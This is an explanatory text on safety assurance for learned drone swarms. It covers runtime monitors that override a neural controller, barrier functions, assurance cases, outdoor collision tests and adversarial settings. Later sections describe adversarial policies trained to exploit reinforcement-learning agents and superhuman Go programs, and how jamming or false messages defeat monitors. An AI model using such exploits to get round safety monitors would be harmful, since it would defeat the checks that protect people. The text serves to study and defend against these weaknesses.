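Zhou and colleagues made their energy-based policy easier to transfer by giving it distances as multiples of the desired spacing between drones. A small quadrotor half a metre from its neighbour and a larger one 2 metres from its neighbour can therefore produce the same input. This helps explain how one policy could fly two very different aircraft, although they still differ physically, for example in how quickly each can stop.

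Outdoor tests of larger teams are rare. *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification* (Phillips, Tran and Bradley, 2026) surveyed 330 papers that presented new methods for swarm control, verification or task management. Only 8 per cent included any outdoor experiment, and 1 per cent, or about three papers, reported flying more than three UAVs outdoors. The survey covered five years of four major robotics and control conferences, so it leaves out company and military trials.

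Phillips and colleagues argue that indoor tests remove two of the biggest difficulties, locating the drones and letting them communicate. A motion-capture room supplies precise positions and a fast local network, while outdoor drones have noisy satellite positions and weaker radios. Their own safety software was at first too slow for the drones' onboard computers, but they later tested it outdoors on eight aircraft.

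### Turning test results into a safety argument

By the time a swarm is ready to fly, its developers may have a proof about one part of the controller, thousands of simulations and a few dozen real flights. An assurance case brings these together in a structured argument that leads from the evidence to a claim about safety. For the search drones, the main claim might be "this team of eight can search this valley without injuring anyone, in winds of up to 8 metres per second". The argument then divides it into smaller claims:

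- The specification covers every serious hazard that the developers and outside reviewers could identify.
- The policy meets the specification in simulation, with a collision rate below 0.1 per cent.
- Real drones behave enough like simulated ones for that result to apply.
- An operator can bring down the whole team if something goes wrong.

Each claim needs its own evidence and a statement of its assumptions. The 3,000 clean missions are evidence for the second claim but not the third. A reviewer can then see what has to be redone after a change. A new motor means checking the third claim again, while a retrained network means checking the second and probably the third. If the policy is readable, the reviewer can also trace a hazard to the relevant rule and the tests of that rule.

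Safety standards for robots have mostly concerned individual machines. *AERoS* (Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues, 2023) therefore adapts an existing safety assurance method for machine learning to the group behaviour of swarms. Its six stages are defining the scope, writing safety requirements, deciding what data and tests the developers need, designing the behaviour, verifying it, and testing it on real robots. Each stage adds a part to the assurance case, and developers return to earlier stages if they find problems later.

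The example is again a robot cloakroom, for which the researchers set numerical requirements. The swarm must have fewer than one high-impact collision (above 0.5 metres per second) in a day of operation without faults. Fewer than 10 per cent of the robots may stand still outside the delivery area. Robots must travel at less than 0.25 metres per second within 3 metres of a visitor. Other requirements cover faults, which matters because a large swarm will often include a broken robot.

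Numerical requirements are much easier to test than "operate safely", but some are still impractical. One allows collisions to increase by less than 0.1 per cent when a tenth of the robots lose communication. Even if the swarm had one collision a day, engineers would need millions of days of simulation to distinguish that increase from chance. They could test a fixed limit on collisions during a communication fault much more easily.

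AERoS is designed for any kind of swarm, including flying ones, but in 2023 it lacked a complete worked example. It also deals with behaviour that emerges from the group rather than with learning. For robots that learn, Abeywickrama and colleagues suggest adding AMLAS, the machine-learning method on which they based AERoS. That would not fully cover a drone team trained by reinforcement learning, because AMLAS was written for models that learn from a fixed set of labelled examples. Developers of such a team would have to supply the missing part of the argument, including why the reward led to safe behaviour and why the training missions resembled the real ones.

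## What catches a bad decision in flight?

A swarm that completes 3,000 simulated missions without a collision may still have one in its first week outdoors. Developers can therefore add runtime assurance, which monitors the drones in flight and overrides the main controller when that controller is about to break a safety limit. The safety block in Fan and colleagues' controller worked this way.

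### How an override works

Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, wrote the main survey of the method. A typical system has four parts:

- The main controller proposes an action. It can be a neural network that nobody has verified, or even a human pilot.
- A monitor predicts whether the action would lead to danger.
- A fallback controller has a simple, trusted action ready, such as braking to a hover.
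- A switching rule determines which of the two actions reaches the motors, and when the main controller gets control back.

The monitor has to act early enough for the fallback to work. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling towards it at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit anything yet, but no driver could stop it in time. The monitor's rules therefore have to identify the situations in which the fallback can still prevent an accident, as well as those that count as accidents.

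For a simple vehicle, engineers can calculate those situations in advance. For a more complicated one, the onboard computer can run a short simulation before each action, with one step of the proposed action followed by the fallback. If the simulated flight stays within the limits and ends in a safe state, such as a hover, the drone takes the proposed action. If not, it switches to the fallback. A drone that starts with a safe fallback will then always have one, as long as the simulation is accurate.

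Handing back control as soon as the danger passes can cause the same jitter as in a state machine, so some systems keep the fallback active until the drone reaches a particular state or an operator clears it to continue.

### The record on fighter aircraft

Runtime assurance has already saved lives on crewed aircraft. In May 2016, a student pilot passed out while turning an F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than 10 seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

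*Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) attributes 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths to flying into the ground. A system that pulls the aircraft up automatically has saved 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*. The US Air Force's Air Combat Command reports that, before the system entered service, testers recorded 1,670 automatic pull-ups on 103 flights without a failure. If those tests were independent and resembled real emergencies, the system probably fails in fewer than 0.2 per cent of pull-ups.

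The designers' priorities were, in order, to do no harm, to avoid interfering with the pilot, and to prevent collisions. One pilot said that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off, leaving them with no protection. The designers asked test pilots to fly towards the ground and pull up when they felt they had to. Based on the results, they set the system to act less than 1.5 seconds before it would be too late to pull up.

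Auto GCAS is good evidence that an override can protect an aircraft whose main controller is unreadable, since nobody can read a pilot's mind. But avoiding the ground, which is fixed and mapped, is easier than avoiding another drone in the swarm, which moves and may be taking evasive action of its own.

### Keeping two drones apart

Switching abruptly to a fallback can wear out motors and interrupt the mission. A control barrier function allows smaller corrections. It is a function h that is zero or positive in situations from which the drones can stay safe, and negative in all others. The override permits only actions that satisfy

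dh/dt + α(h) ≥ 0

where dh/dt is how fast h changes under the action, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. When h is large, the drones are far from danger and h may fall quickly. When h reaches zero, it may not fall any further.

Suppose two drones are flying straight at each other and must stay at least 2 metres apart. If d is the distance between them, a designer could choose h = d − 2 and α(h) = 0.5h. The condition then limits their closing speed:

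closing speed ≤ 0.5(d − 2)

Two drones may close at up to 10 metres per second when they are 22 metres apart, up to 4 when they are 10 metres apart, and not at all at 2 metres. If their policies output a closing speed of 6 metres per second when they are 10 metres apart, the override reduces it to 4, because it selects the permitted action closest to the proposed one.

This version assumes that the drones can change speed instantly. For drones that need room to brake, a better choice while they approach each other is

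h = d − 2 − c²/(2a)

where c is the closing speed and a is how quickly the two can reduce it by braking together. If each drone flies at 10 metres per second and brakes at 2 metres per second squared, then c is 20, a is 4, and they must start braking at least 52 metres apart. At 40 metres they are still obeying the 2-metre rule, but h is already negative and braking alone can no longer prevent a violation.

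The Robotarium, a laboratory that lets people run their own code remotely on a swarm of small wheeled robots, uses barrier functions to prevent collisions. Verifying every visitor's program would take far too long, so the staff treat each one as a black box. Hobbs and colleagues explain that the robots' movements are simple enough for engineers to work out exactly which situations are safe.

### Certificates that are neural networks

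Finding a suitable h for a complicated aircraft is often difficult, so researchers sometimes train a neural network to serve as h, usually alongside the policy. This network, called a neural barrier certificate, proves that the policy is safe only if its output is zero or positive in every starting situation, its output is negative in every unsafe situation, and the barrier condition holds wherever its output is zero or positive.

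Checking these conditions in every state runs into the same state explosion as model checking. Two drones flying at the same height have eight variables, because each drone has two position coordinates and two velocity components. A grid with 100 values for each variable would have 100⁸, or 10¹⁶, points.

*Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) presents a monitor that checks the certificate during the mission, and only in situations the vehicle could reach soon. If the certificate fails in any of them, the monitor gives a warning and can trigger a fallback. The monitor does not need access to the policy.

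If the monitor reads the vehicle's state every ε seconds and the fallback needs s seconds to work, each check must look 2ε + s seconds ahead and finish within ε seconds. For example, a monitor that reads the state every 0.1 seconds, with a fallback that needs 2 seconds, must look 2.2 seconds ahead and finish each check within 0.1 seconds.

Henzinger and colleagues illustrate the savings by comparing the full grid with a single path, which would need only about 100 points. A real monitor saves less because it must also check the region around the path. If that region covered a tenth of the range of each of the eight numbers, a grid would still need 10⁸ points. Their program avoids a grid by working through the linear pieces of the neural network. They demonstrated it on a satellite approaching another spacecraft, so it is unclear how well it would work for a swarm.

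### Eight drones ordered to the same point

Phillips and colleagues tested runtime assurance on real drones outdoors. Their eight quadrotors each carried a small Raspberry Pi computer and a low-power radio, and repeated these steps every half second:

1. The drone estimates its position and velocity, allowing for errors of 1.5 metres and 1.5 metres per second. It then calculates a box meant to contain everywhere it could be during the next 4 seconds, which is an approximation of its reachable set.
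2. It broadcasts the box to its teammates.
3. When a teammate's box arrives, the drone checks that it has not expired and whether it overlaps its own.
4. If the boxes overlap, the drone brakes and hovers until the ground station clears it to continue.

During a harmless tracking mission over 7,800 square metres, the ground station ordered all the drones to the same position and altitude to imitate a serious mistake by the main controller. The monitors detected every impending collision, on average 3.2 seconds ahead, and the drones avoided them all.

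A simplified example shows how the warning works. Two drones fly straight towards each other at 10 metres per second. With the allowance for error, each could be moving at 11.5 metres per second and could already be 1.5 metres further forward than it thinks. Its box therefore extends

1.5 + 4 × 11.5 = 47.5 metres

ahead, and the two boxes meet when the drones are about 95 metres apart. At a closing speed of 20 metres per second, that is 4.75 seconds before they would collide. If they brake at 5 metres per second squared, each needs only 10 metres to stop.

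The researchers count 140 flights by individual drones, including those in six swarm flights with all eight. They also report 140 attempts to force a collision, so it is unclear how many separate orders the ground station sent. Even if all 140 attempts were independent, the true failure rate could be as high as 2.1 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence, and eight drones responding to the same order would not count as independent tests.

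The test was also easier than some real emergencies. The whole team was converging on one point, so a drone could get its warning from any of seven teammates. If two drones at the edge of a formation were about to collide, each would depend on messages from just one other drone.

### What limited the system

The radio was the weakest part. On average, each drone received only about 60 per cent of the messages it should have. In a flight from the first phase of the trial, the messages that arrived took 0.3 to 0.6 seconds on average, and none took more than a second. In the second phase, each drone's longest delay was between 1.9 and 2.8 seconds.

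A drone keeps moving while its message is delayed. In the head-on example, a delay of 2.8 seconds puts the teammate's box 28 metres behind where it should be, so the overlap appears at about 67 metres instead of 95, which still leaves room to brake. Each lost message adds another half second, in which the drones close by 10 metres.

If each message has a 60 per cent chance of arriving, the chance that at least one of five gets through is

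1 − 0.4⁵ ≈ 0.99

Phillips and colleagues use this result to work out how often the drones should broadcast. The result assumes that message losses are independent, but a hill between two drones could block all five messages. Their formula also contains a sign error. If the drones broadcast every P seconds and the delay is τ, the fifth message arrives after 4P + τ seconds. It must arrive within the look-ahead T, so P can be at most (T − τ)/4. The paper gives (T + τ)/4, which would let drones broadcast less often when messages are slower. The half-second interval was short enough for the average delay, but for a delay of 2.8 seconds the corrected limit is 0.3 seconds, and even that leaves no time to brake after the fifth message.

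Computing power was much less of a problem than the radio. From the first-phase timings, the researchers calculated that each onboard computer could check boxes from a swarm of 3,968 drones. Collision checks took longer in the second phase, which would lower the limit to about 630 drones by the same formula. The radio would fail with far fewer drones than that. Eight drones send 16 messages per second, and the network already lost 40 per cent of them, whereas 3,968 drones would send nearly 8,000 per second. Phillips and colleagues suggest giving each drone its own time slot for transmitting.

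The monitor had a timing fault too. It was supposed to spend 5 milliseconds calculating each box but sometimes took 16, because it started another round of improvements whenever any time remained. The researchers fixed this by having it first predict whether the next round would finish in time.

Large boxes make false alarms more likely. By the same arithmetic, even a hovering drone's box extends 7.5 metres in each direction, so two drones hovering side by side need about 15 metres between them to avoid a false alarm. Each box also covers the full 4 seconds, so two drones that would pass through the same place 3 seconds apart may both stop. A team flying through a narrow gate could not use these settings. A shorter look-ahead would shrink the boxes, but with a look-ahead of 1 second, a message delayed by 2 seconds would be useless.

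The boxes can be too small, though, because the published motion model assumes that a drone keeps its current velocity, within an error margin of 1.5 metres per second. A hovering drone that accelerates at 3 metres per second squared exceeds that margin after half a second. Fresh boxes soon correct the prediction, but a single box does not contain every position the drone could reach. The trial is therefore good evidence that the method can work outdoors, but it does not guarantee that the drones will never collide.

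### When a fallback endangers the team

An action that protects one drone can be dangerous when a whole team takes it, or when only some of the team does.

| Fallback | Why it can protect one drone | What can go wrong in a swarm |
|---|---|---|
| Brake and hover | The drone stops moving towards the danger | A drone behind it brakes too late |
| Land immediately | The drone leaves the air before its battery runs out | The whole team lands on water or among people |
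| Fly home | The drone returns to a place known to be safe | The whole team converges on one route |
| Circle, for aircraft that cannot hover | The aircraft stays in a known area | Neighbouring circles overlap |

Suppose two drones fly one behind the other at 10 metres per second, 20 metres apart, and brake equally hard. If the rear drone starts braking half a second after the front one, the gap shrinks to 15 metres. If it starts 2.5 seconds after, the two collide.

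The wrong fallback can also cause heavy losses without any collision. An emergency landing, for example, is sensible over an empty field but not over a river. The Technology Innovation Institute's *Building Safer Collectives of Autonomous Robots with Secure Runtime Assurance* describes a light show with 500 drones in Melbourne in July 2023. After a technical fault, as many as 440 of them tried to land in the Yarra River, and the operators lost almost 350.

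Two overrides on the same drone may conflict. A drone about to hit the ground and leave its permitted area might need to climb to avoid the first danger and turn to avoid the second. Hobbs and colleagues describe a modular design that deals with the most urgent danger first, as a human pilot would, but the drone may cross the boundary in the meantime. An integrated design looks for a manoeuvre that avoids both dangers, but it takes longer to develop and costs more. In a swarm, the choice would also have to account for teammates, since a drone that climbs to avoid one teammate may fly into another.

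Overrides can cause deadlock too. In the earlier barrier-function example, the two drones slow down as they approach each other. If each has a goal behind the other and flies as fast as the condition allows, they will be 2.13 metres apart after 10 seconds and barely moving. Both are obeying the safety rule, but they cannot get past each other and may hover until their batteries run low.

Grover, Liu and Sycara (2019), in *Deadlock Analysis and Resolution for Multi-Robot Systems (Extended Version)*, showed that deadlocked robots are in a balance of forces at the edge of the safe region. These deadlocks get roughly exponentially harder to analyse as the number of robots grows. Grover and colleagues developed a decentralised method that provably gets robots out of deadlock and on to their goals, and tested it in simulations of two and three robots and on small wheeled robots. According to *The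 Before, During and After of Multi-Robot Deadlock* (2022), deadlock keeps robots safe when they are about to break a safety rule. Switching off the override to free them would therefore be dangerous.

More recent methods try to resolve deadlock without giving up the safety limit. *Adaptive Deadlock Avoidance for Decentralized Multi-agent Systems via CBF-inspired Risk Measurement* (2025) adds a measure that indicates when robots need to act on a deadlock, and the method worked in simulations and on real robots. *LIVEPOINT* (2025) changes the robots' speeds to prevent deadlock. Its proof that a suitable change always exists assumes that no two robots have the same velocity, so a team of identical drones might need another way to break ties.

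### Policies that rely on being corrected

A policy trained with an override may come to depend on it, as Hamilton and colleagues found in their two-dimensional docking task. When they penalised policies each time the override intervened, the gap between success rates with the override on and off narrowed from 58 to 27 percentage points, but success with the override on also fell, from 92 to 73 per cent. In a three-dimensional version, policies trained with the penalty did about equally well with and without the override.

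Chance also affected whether a policy became dependent. Policies trained the same way, except for the random numbers used, had different outcomes. Engineers therefore have to check every new policy for dependence, even if the training method stays the same.

A policy that depends on an override to catch its bad decisions is a greater concern in a swarm, because an override that relies on radio messages can fail for many drones at once. If those drones all run copies of the same policy, they are all left without that protection at the same time.

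Hamilton and colleagues got their most consistently good results by training without an override and penalising policies for entering unsafe situations. Developers who train in simulation could do the same and add the override afterwards. This method would not suit training on real aircraft, because the policy has to enter unsafe situations to learn from the penalty.

Counting how often the override intervenes can also reveal a poor policy. In one pendulum experiment in *Learning When to Act*, the policy could no longer choose how long to wait between commands, and the override intervened in 80.6 per cent of steps. A test that recorded only whether the pendulum stayed up might not have shown how little the policy contributed.

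### Does a verified monitor make a readable policy unnecessary?

A monitor that can override the main controller is an appealing way to catch bad decisions in flight. Hobbs and colleagues point out that a monitor is usually easier to verify than the main controller, and engineers can keep the same proof when they retrain the network. Auto GCAS and the Robotarium both show that an override can protect machines from an unverified controller.

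But the accident rate also depends on how often the override has to act. The Air Force Research Laboratory estimates that Auto GCAS can prevent 98 per cent of the crashes it was designed for. An equally reliable drone override would fail about once every 5,000 flight hours if it had to act once every 100 hours, but about once every five hours if it had to act ten times an hour. Hobbs and colleagues therefore say that runtime assurance does not replace the need for some confidence in the main controller. Engineers can gain that confidence either by reading the policy or by counting how often the drones get into danger in simulated missions with the override off.

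A readable policy could sometimes make the override unnecessary. Hobbs and colleagues advise against runtime assurance when a simple controller can do the job or engineers can check the main controller exhaustively. An override adds cost, more parts that can fail and, where security is a concern, more ways for an attacker to interfere. For a few drones inspecting a field along well-separated routes, a short set of verified rules may be safer than a neural network with a monitor.

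For harder tasks, a learned policy with a verified monitor is a reasonable choice, provided the limits can be stated precisely and the drones can measure whether they are about to break them. The monitor will miss errors that break no limit, such as searching the wrong valley. The monitor and fallback should still be readable. Pilots trusted Auto GCAS partly because they already knew its one manoeuvre from their training. Similarly, an engineer who knows nothing about the learned policy can still question Phillips and colleagues' rule for overriding it, which is to brake whenever two boxes overlap.

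## What changes when there is an enemy?

Wind can push two drones together by chance, but an enemy looks for the conditions they handle worst and can change tactics after seeing how they respond. Tests, proofs and in-flight monitors all depend on assumptions about a swarm's surroundings, and an enemy has a reason to violate every one of those assumptions. A combat controller is therefore harder to verify than a search controller, even if their software is similar.

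### A probability that depends on the opponent

Suppose a team of drones guards a site and can use either of two formations to intercept an intruder. The table gives the chance that two teammates collide during an interception.

| | Intruder from the north | Intruder from the south |
|---|---|---|
| Formation A | 2% | 26% |
| Formation B | 14% | 2% |

If the simulated intruder always comes from the north, formation A looks seven times as safe as B. In 3,000 simulated missions with A, engineers would see about 60 collisions and could place the collision rate between roughly 1.5 and 2.5 per cent. That estimate holds only for intruders from the north. Once a real opponent notices that the team always uses A, it comes from the south, and the rate rises to 26 per cent. Running more missions against the same simulated intruder would narrow the estimate without revealing this higher rate.

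Engineers can measure how often strong gusts occur and weight their tests to match. An intruder's actions have no fixed frequency, because they depend on what the drones do.

A team that must commit to one formation should choose B, whose worst rate is 14 per cent. It can do better by choosing at random before each mission, with a one-third chance of A and a two-thirds chance of B. The collision rate is then

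north: ⅓ × 2 + ⅔ × 14 = 10 per cent

south: ⅓ × 26 + ⅔ × 2 = 10 per cent

The opponent no longer gains anything by changing direction. Game theorists call this 10 per cent the value of the game, and write it as

V = min over π of max over σ of P(π, σ)

where π is the swarm's policy, including any random choices, σ is the opponent's policy, and P is the chance of a collision when the two meet. A test against one simulated opponent gives P for a single σ. A safety claim about combat needs the maximum.

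### Strong policies and unusual opponents

A trained policy may have many weaknesses, and a program can search for them. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) froze policies that already played simulated robot games well and trained new opponents solely to beat them. In one game, a two-legged runner has to get past a blocker. An ordinary blocker won 47 per cent of games. The new blocker lay contorted on the ground throughout and won 86 per cent, with less than 3 per cent as much training as the runner.

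The fallen blocker won because the runner could see it. When the researchers hid the blocker's position, the runner won 99 per cent of games, although it did worse against ordinary opponents when it couldn't see them. Blockers that moved at random or not at all won less than 1 per cent, so a tester who tried only ordinary and random opponents would have missed the weakness. Retraining the runner protected it against that blocker, but a second search found another opponent that could beat it.

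The attack worked better against humanoid robots than against simpler four-legged ones. An opponent with a four-legged body has fewer ways to affect what the other player observes. This could matter for swarms because 35 of the 102 inputs to Fan and colleagues' network describe enemy aircraft, so an opponent can influence about a third of the inputs just by moving.

Much stronger systems have the same problem. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an attack on KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go far better than any person. The attacking program won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo, according to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, and one of the researchers learned to win the same way without a computer's help.

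Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. For the first, KataGo's developer had trained it on positions from the attack, after which it never lost to the original attacker. The attacker was then trained further, with 8 per cent as much computing power as the defence had needed, and won 92 per cent of games. The second defence alternated attack and defence for nine rounds, but a newly trained attacker still won 81 per cent of games. The third, a different type of neural network, also lost. Letting the program examine more positions before each move weakened some of the attacks, but a drone that must act within milliseconds has little time for that.

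Go should be an easy case because both players see the whole board and can make only legal moves, neither of which is true for drones. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gavin and Bronz, 2026) simulates three pursuers trying to catch an evading drone within 10 seconds. Each pairing below played 10,000 games. The scripted evader moves away from the pursuers by a fixed formula, while the learned evader trained against a growing collection of pursuers.

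| Pursuers | Caught the scripted evader | Caught the learned evader | Pursuer crashed, scripted evader | Pursuer crashed, learned evader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only against the scripted evader | 65.2% | 3.5% | 11.9% | 84.3% |
| Trained against a growing collection of evaders | 88.1% | 88.4% | 4.1% | 7.7% |
| Hand-written attraction and repulsion | 50.9% | 0.5% | 14.5% | 1.8% |

The first row is the most worrying for safety. Pursuers that had faced only one evader failed to catch a better one and crashed in most games, even though the evader was not rewarded for making them crash. An opponent that aimed to cause accidents might do even more damage.

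The hand-written rules failed more safely. They steered the pursuers towards the evader and away from teammates and walls, so the pursuers trailed behind the evader and hardly ever crashed. Hand-written rules were not always safe, though. When Gavin and Bronz combined the repulsion with a missile-style guidance law, the pursuers caught more evaders but crashed in 39.5 per cent of games against the learned evader.

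Training against many opponents helped, but the comparison did not include an evader trained from scratch to beat the finished pursuers. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that kind of test for the video game Street Fighter. A new opponent trained against one frozen policy won 96 per cent of games from one side of the screen and 91 per cent from the other. Training against a league of varied opponents made policies harder to exploit, but it was still hard to produce policies without exploitable weaknesses. The stalemate between Fan and colleagues' two teams is also weak evidence, because each team had learned to hold off only the other.

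Longer training does not always make a policy safer. *AgilePE* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained two drones together, a pursuer that tried to keep the other drone in view and an evader that tried to escape. The evader was then tested at several stages of training against the same scripted pursuer. It was in view 9.5 per cent of the time at the start, 4.0 per cent after 2,000 rounds of training and 12.3 per cent at the end. It had kept adapting to its training partner and lost some of its skill against a different pursuer. The newest version of a combat policy therefore needs testing against old opponents as well as new ones.

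### Checking against every opponent

A mathematical check could cover opponents that no search happens to find. If the swarm's policy is frozen, only the opponent has choices left, and a program can work backwards to find the most damaging one in each situation s:

p(s) = max over moves a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) p(s′)

Here p(s) is the highest chance of an eventual collision that the opponent can cause from situation s, and P(s′ | s, a) is the chance that the opponent's move a leads to situation s′. The value of p is 1 once a collision has happened and 0 if the mission has ended without one. Gleave and colleagues also reduce the problem to one player, but they search for good moves for the opponent by trial and error and don't prove that these are the worst possible.

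Choosing a safe policy for the swarm is harder when there is an enemy, because both sides have choices. If they move at the same time, then in every situation the program has to solve a table like the one for the two formations.

PRISM-games, an extension of the model checker that Farooq and Iqbal used, can do this for small problems. An engineer can use it to check whether a team has any strategy that keeps the chance of a collision below 1 per cent, whatever its opponents do. *Automatic Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Systems* (2020) applies it to problems that include computer security and robot navigation. Another example, PRISM's *Human-in-the-Loop UAV Mission Planning*, concerns one drone and one human operator watching a road network.

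Swarms are far larger problems. The tool constructs the entire game, as *Probabilistic Model Checking for Strategic Equilibria-based Decision Making* (2022) explains. On Farooq and Iqbal's grid of 400 cells, five drones facing five opponents have 400¹⁰, or about 10²⁶, combinations of positions. If each drone can stay put or move in four directions, a team has 5⁵ = 3,125 joint moves, so the table of both teams' moves in a single situation has nearly 10 million entries.

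Checking drones in pairs would not solve the problem, because an opponent can make the rest of the team behave in ways that do not appear in Farooq and Iqbal's recorded missions.

Learned swarms are also difficult to analyze with tools like PRISM-games, which assume an explicit model of how each situation leads to the next, as *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out. A swarm trained in a simulator comes with a neural network and a program that generates flights, but no list of situations and probabilities. Differential game theory, an older branch of mathematics, handles continuous motion, but Tang and colleagues note that it scales poorly to the full dynamics of a flying drone.

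Even a small model needs numbers that nobody knows exactly. *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (He and Parker, 2026) calls exact probabilities unrealistic in many real settings, and extends PRISM-games to accept ranges and assume the worst value in each. This accounts for uncertainty about the events in the model, but not for a move that the engineer left out. If the model limits opponents to 20 metres per second, a result for "every opponent" does not cover one that flies at 30.

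The model may also need to include agents that belong to neither side. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies attacks made through such agents, and warns that defences can collapse when attackers retrain and their number changes.

Some worst-case requirements are impossible to meet. If an opponent is faster than the drones and willing to ram them, no policy can guarantee that every drone survives. A requirement that no drone hits a teammate is more promising, because the team controls more of what determines the outcome. A proof must still cover an opponent that blocks the space a drone would normally dodge into.

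### Jammed and false messages

A proof about a swarm often includes an assumption about its radio. Phillips and colleagues, for example, assume that message losses are independent, but a jammer can violate that assumption by blocking every message at once.

Tests with random losses may badly underestimate the damage that a deliberate opponent can do. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) reports experiments where an adversary removes some of the moves of game-playing agents. In one family of simplified poker games, targeted removal had 2.2 times the effect of random removal in a game with 50 states, and 4.8 times in one with 5,531. The agents did not recover with further training. Jamming similarly removes a drone's option to warn a teammate, and an opponent would jam when the warning matters.

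False messages can be worse than missing ones because the drones act on them. Another 50 of the 102 inputs to Fan and colleagues' network come from teammates' reports, so an opponent that moved, jammed links and sent false reports could influence 85 inputs in total. A proof that the safety block works when positions are accurate would not apply if false reports made them inaccurate.

Cryptographic signatures let drones reject messages from outsiders, but they do not stop jamming, and a captured drone may still hold a valid key. Simple rules, such as taking the median (the middle value), can limit the harm from a false report. Suppose five teammates report an intruder at distances of 98, 100, 101, 102 and 500 metres from the site. The average is about 180 metres, but the median is 101. The median would still be an honest value if two of the five reports were false readings of 500 metres, but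 not if three were. An engineer can state and check that limit without knowing anything about the policy that uses the result.

Learned defences are harder to rely on in this way. *ARMOR* (2025) presents a drone controller that, in simulation, handled single types of sensor attack not included in its training. It did worse when several sensors were attacked at once, which a capable opponent would try. The experiments used one model of drone, so they did not cover attacks on a team's messages.

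### When stopping is not safe

The fallbacks that runtime assurance relies on may not be safe in combat. A drone that brakes and hovers under fire is an easy target. Landing may let the enemy capture the aircraft and its software, or leave explosives where civilians can reach them.

An armed opponent undermines both the fallback manoeuvre and the usual safety proof. The proof assumes that the fallback ends in a safe state, but there may be no such state if the opponent can reach the hovering drone.

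A drone can retreat instead, but that can also fail. *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Selmonaj, Szehr and colleagues, 2025) describes a separate escape policy trained for simulated fighter aircraft. Against the paper's strongest attacking policy, the whole team escaped in more than half of battles with up to three aircraft a side, but losses became more likely as the battles grew. These aircraft had perfect information about their surroundings, whereas a drone that retreats because it has lost contact with its team would have much less.

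Rewarding speed and distance made the escape policy worse, partly because faster aircraft left the permitted area more often. The points for keeping its distance could also leave an aircraft with a positive total even if it was destroyed. A fallback policy trained by trial and error therefore needs the same scrutiny as the policy it backs up.

An opponent may also trigger a fallback on purpose. If drones brake whenever another aircraft comes close, a single intruder could hold up the whole team. Making the fallback less sensitive would reduce that risk but leave less time to prevent a collision.

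Designers can let a drone be lost, which they could not do with a crewed aircraft. They can therefore rank harm to people as the worst danger, collisions with other drones in the swarm second and loss of the drone last. A drone that cannot both survive and stay away from a village should then stay away from the village, even if it is lost. People can write and inspect this ranking as a short list of rules, but the drone still needs the village's location to follow them.

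### "Do not harm civilians"

Rules of engagement are orders that set out when and how armed forces may use force. Some are easy to express in software. A designer can mark areas where drones may not fire, set the hours of an operation, or require a person to confirm each target. A monitor can check these rules against a map, a clock or a signed message.

A rule against harming civilians is different because, like the rule "propose only military vehicles", it relies on a classifier's label. What the software can actually check is

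□ (fire → the classifier reports no civilian nearby)

A model checker could prove that the controller always obeys this formula, and the drone could still kill civilians whom the classifier had missed.

Even an accurate classifier can pick mostly wrong targets when real targets are rare. Suppose an area contains 1,000 civilian vehicles and 10 military ones, and the classifier mistakes 1 per cent of the civilian vehicles for military ones and correctly recognises 90 per cent of the military ones. It labels 19 vehicles as military, of which 10 are civilian. If the opponent moves half of its vehicles elsewhere, the classifier still mislabels 10 civilian vehicles but correctly labels only four or five military ones. The share of its targets that are civilian rises from about 53 per cent to about 69 per cent, although the software has not changed.

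Recognition is only part of the problem. The same person may be a threat while carrying a weapon and a casualty a minute later. Deciding whether an attack would cause too much incidental harm also requires comparing that harm with what the attack is meant to achieve, which no sensor measures. A readable policy can show which labels and thresholds the designer used in place of these judgements, but readability cannot make those substitutes adequate.

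### Updates and mixed teams

According to Gleave and colleagues, developers of safety-critical systems normally validate a model and then freeze it so that further training cannot introduce new faults. In combat, a frozen policy gives the enemy time to find and exploit its weaknesses, as the Go attacks and the robot games both illustrate. Updating the policy may defeat the latest attack, but the controller in flight is then no longer the one that was tested. If an enemy changes tactics every two weeks and a full set of tests takes three weeks, no version will be fully tested against the current tactics before it flies.

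Switching between frozen policies has a similar problem. *Real-Time Policy Optimization for UAV Swarms Based on Evolution Strategies* (2024) describes an attacking swarm that has several trained sets of network weights. At intervals during a simulated battle, the software runs quick simulations of how each set would do from that point on, and switches to the best. This improved performance by about 10 per cent. But with four sets and ten decision points, the swarm could use more than a million sequences of sets, so testing each set separately would not be enough. The quick simulations also need a model of the enemy, so they are subject to the original uncertainty about how the enemy will behave.

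Engineers can keep some of the evidence by updating only part of the controller. In *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents*, Dantas, Maximo and Yoneyama (2026) replaced one node of a fighter aircraft's behaviour tree with a learned policy. Hand-written branches still handled collision avoidance, reactions to threats and the return to base. Engineers who retrain such a policy have to repeat the battle tests, but they can keep a proof about a branch if the proof holds whatever the policy does.

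Teams that mix manufacturers need even more evidence. Two drones approaching head-on pass safely if each dodges to its own right, or if each dodges to its own left. If one manufacturer chose right and the other chose left, both drones move to the same side and may collide, even though each type passed every test with drones of the same type. A force with three makes of drone and four software versions of each has 12 types and 78 possible pairings, counting pairs of the same type.

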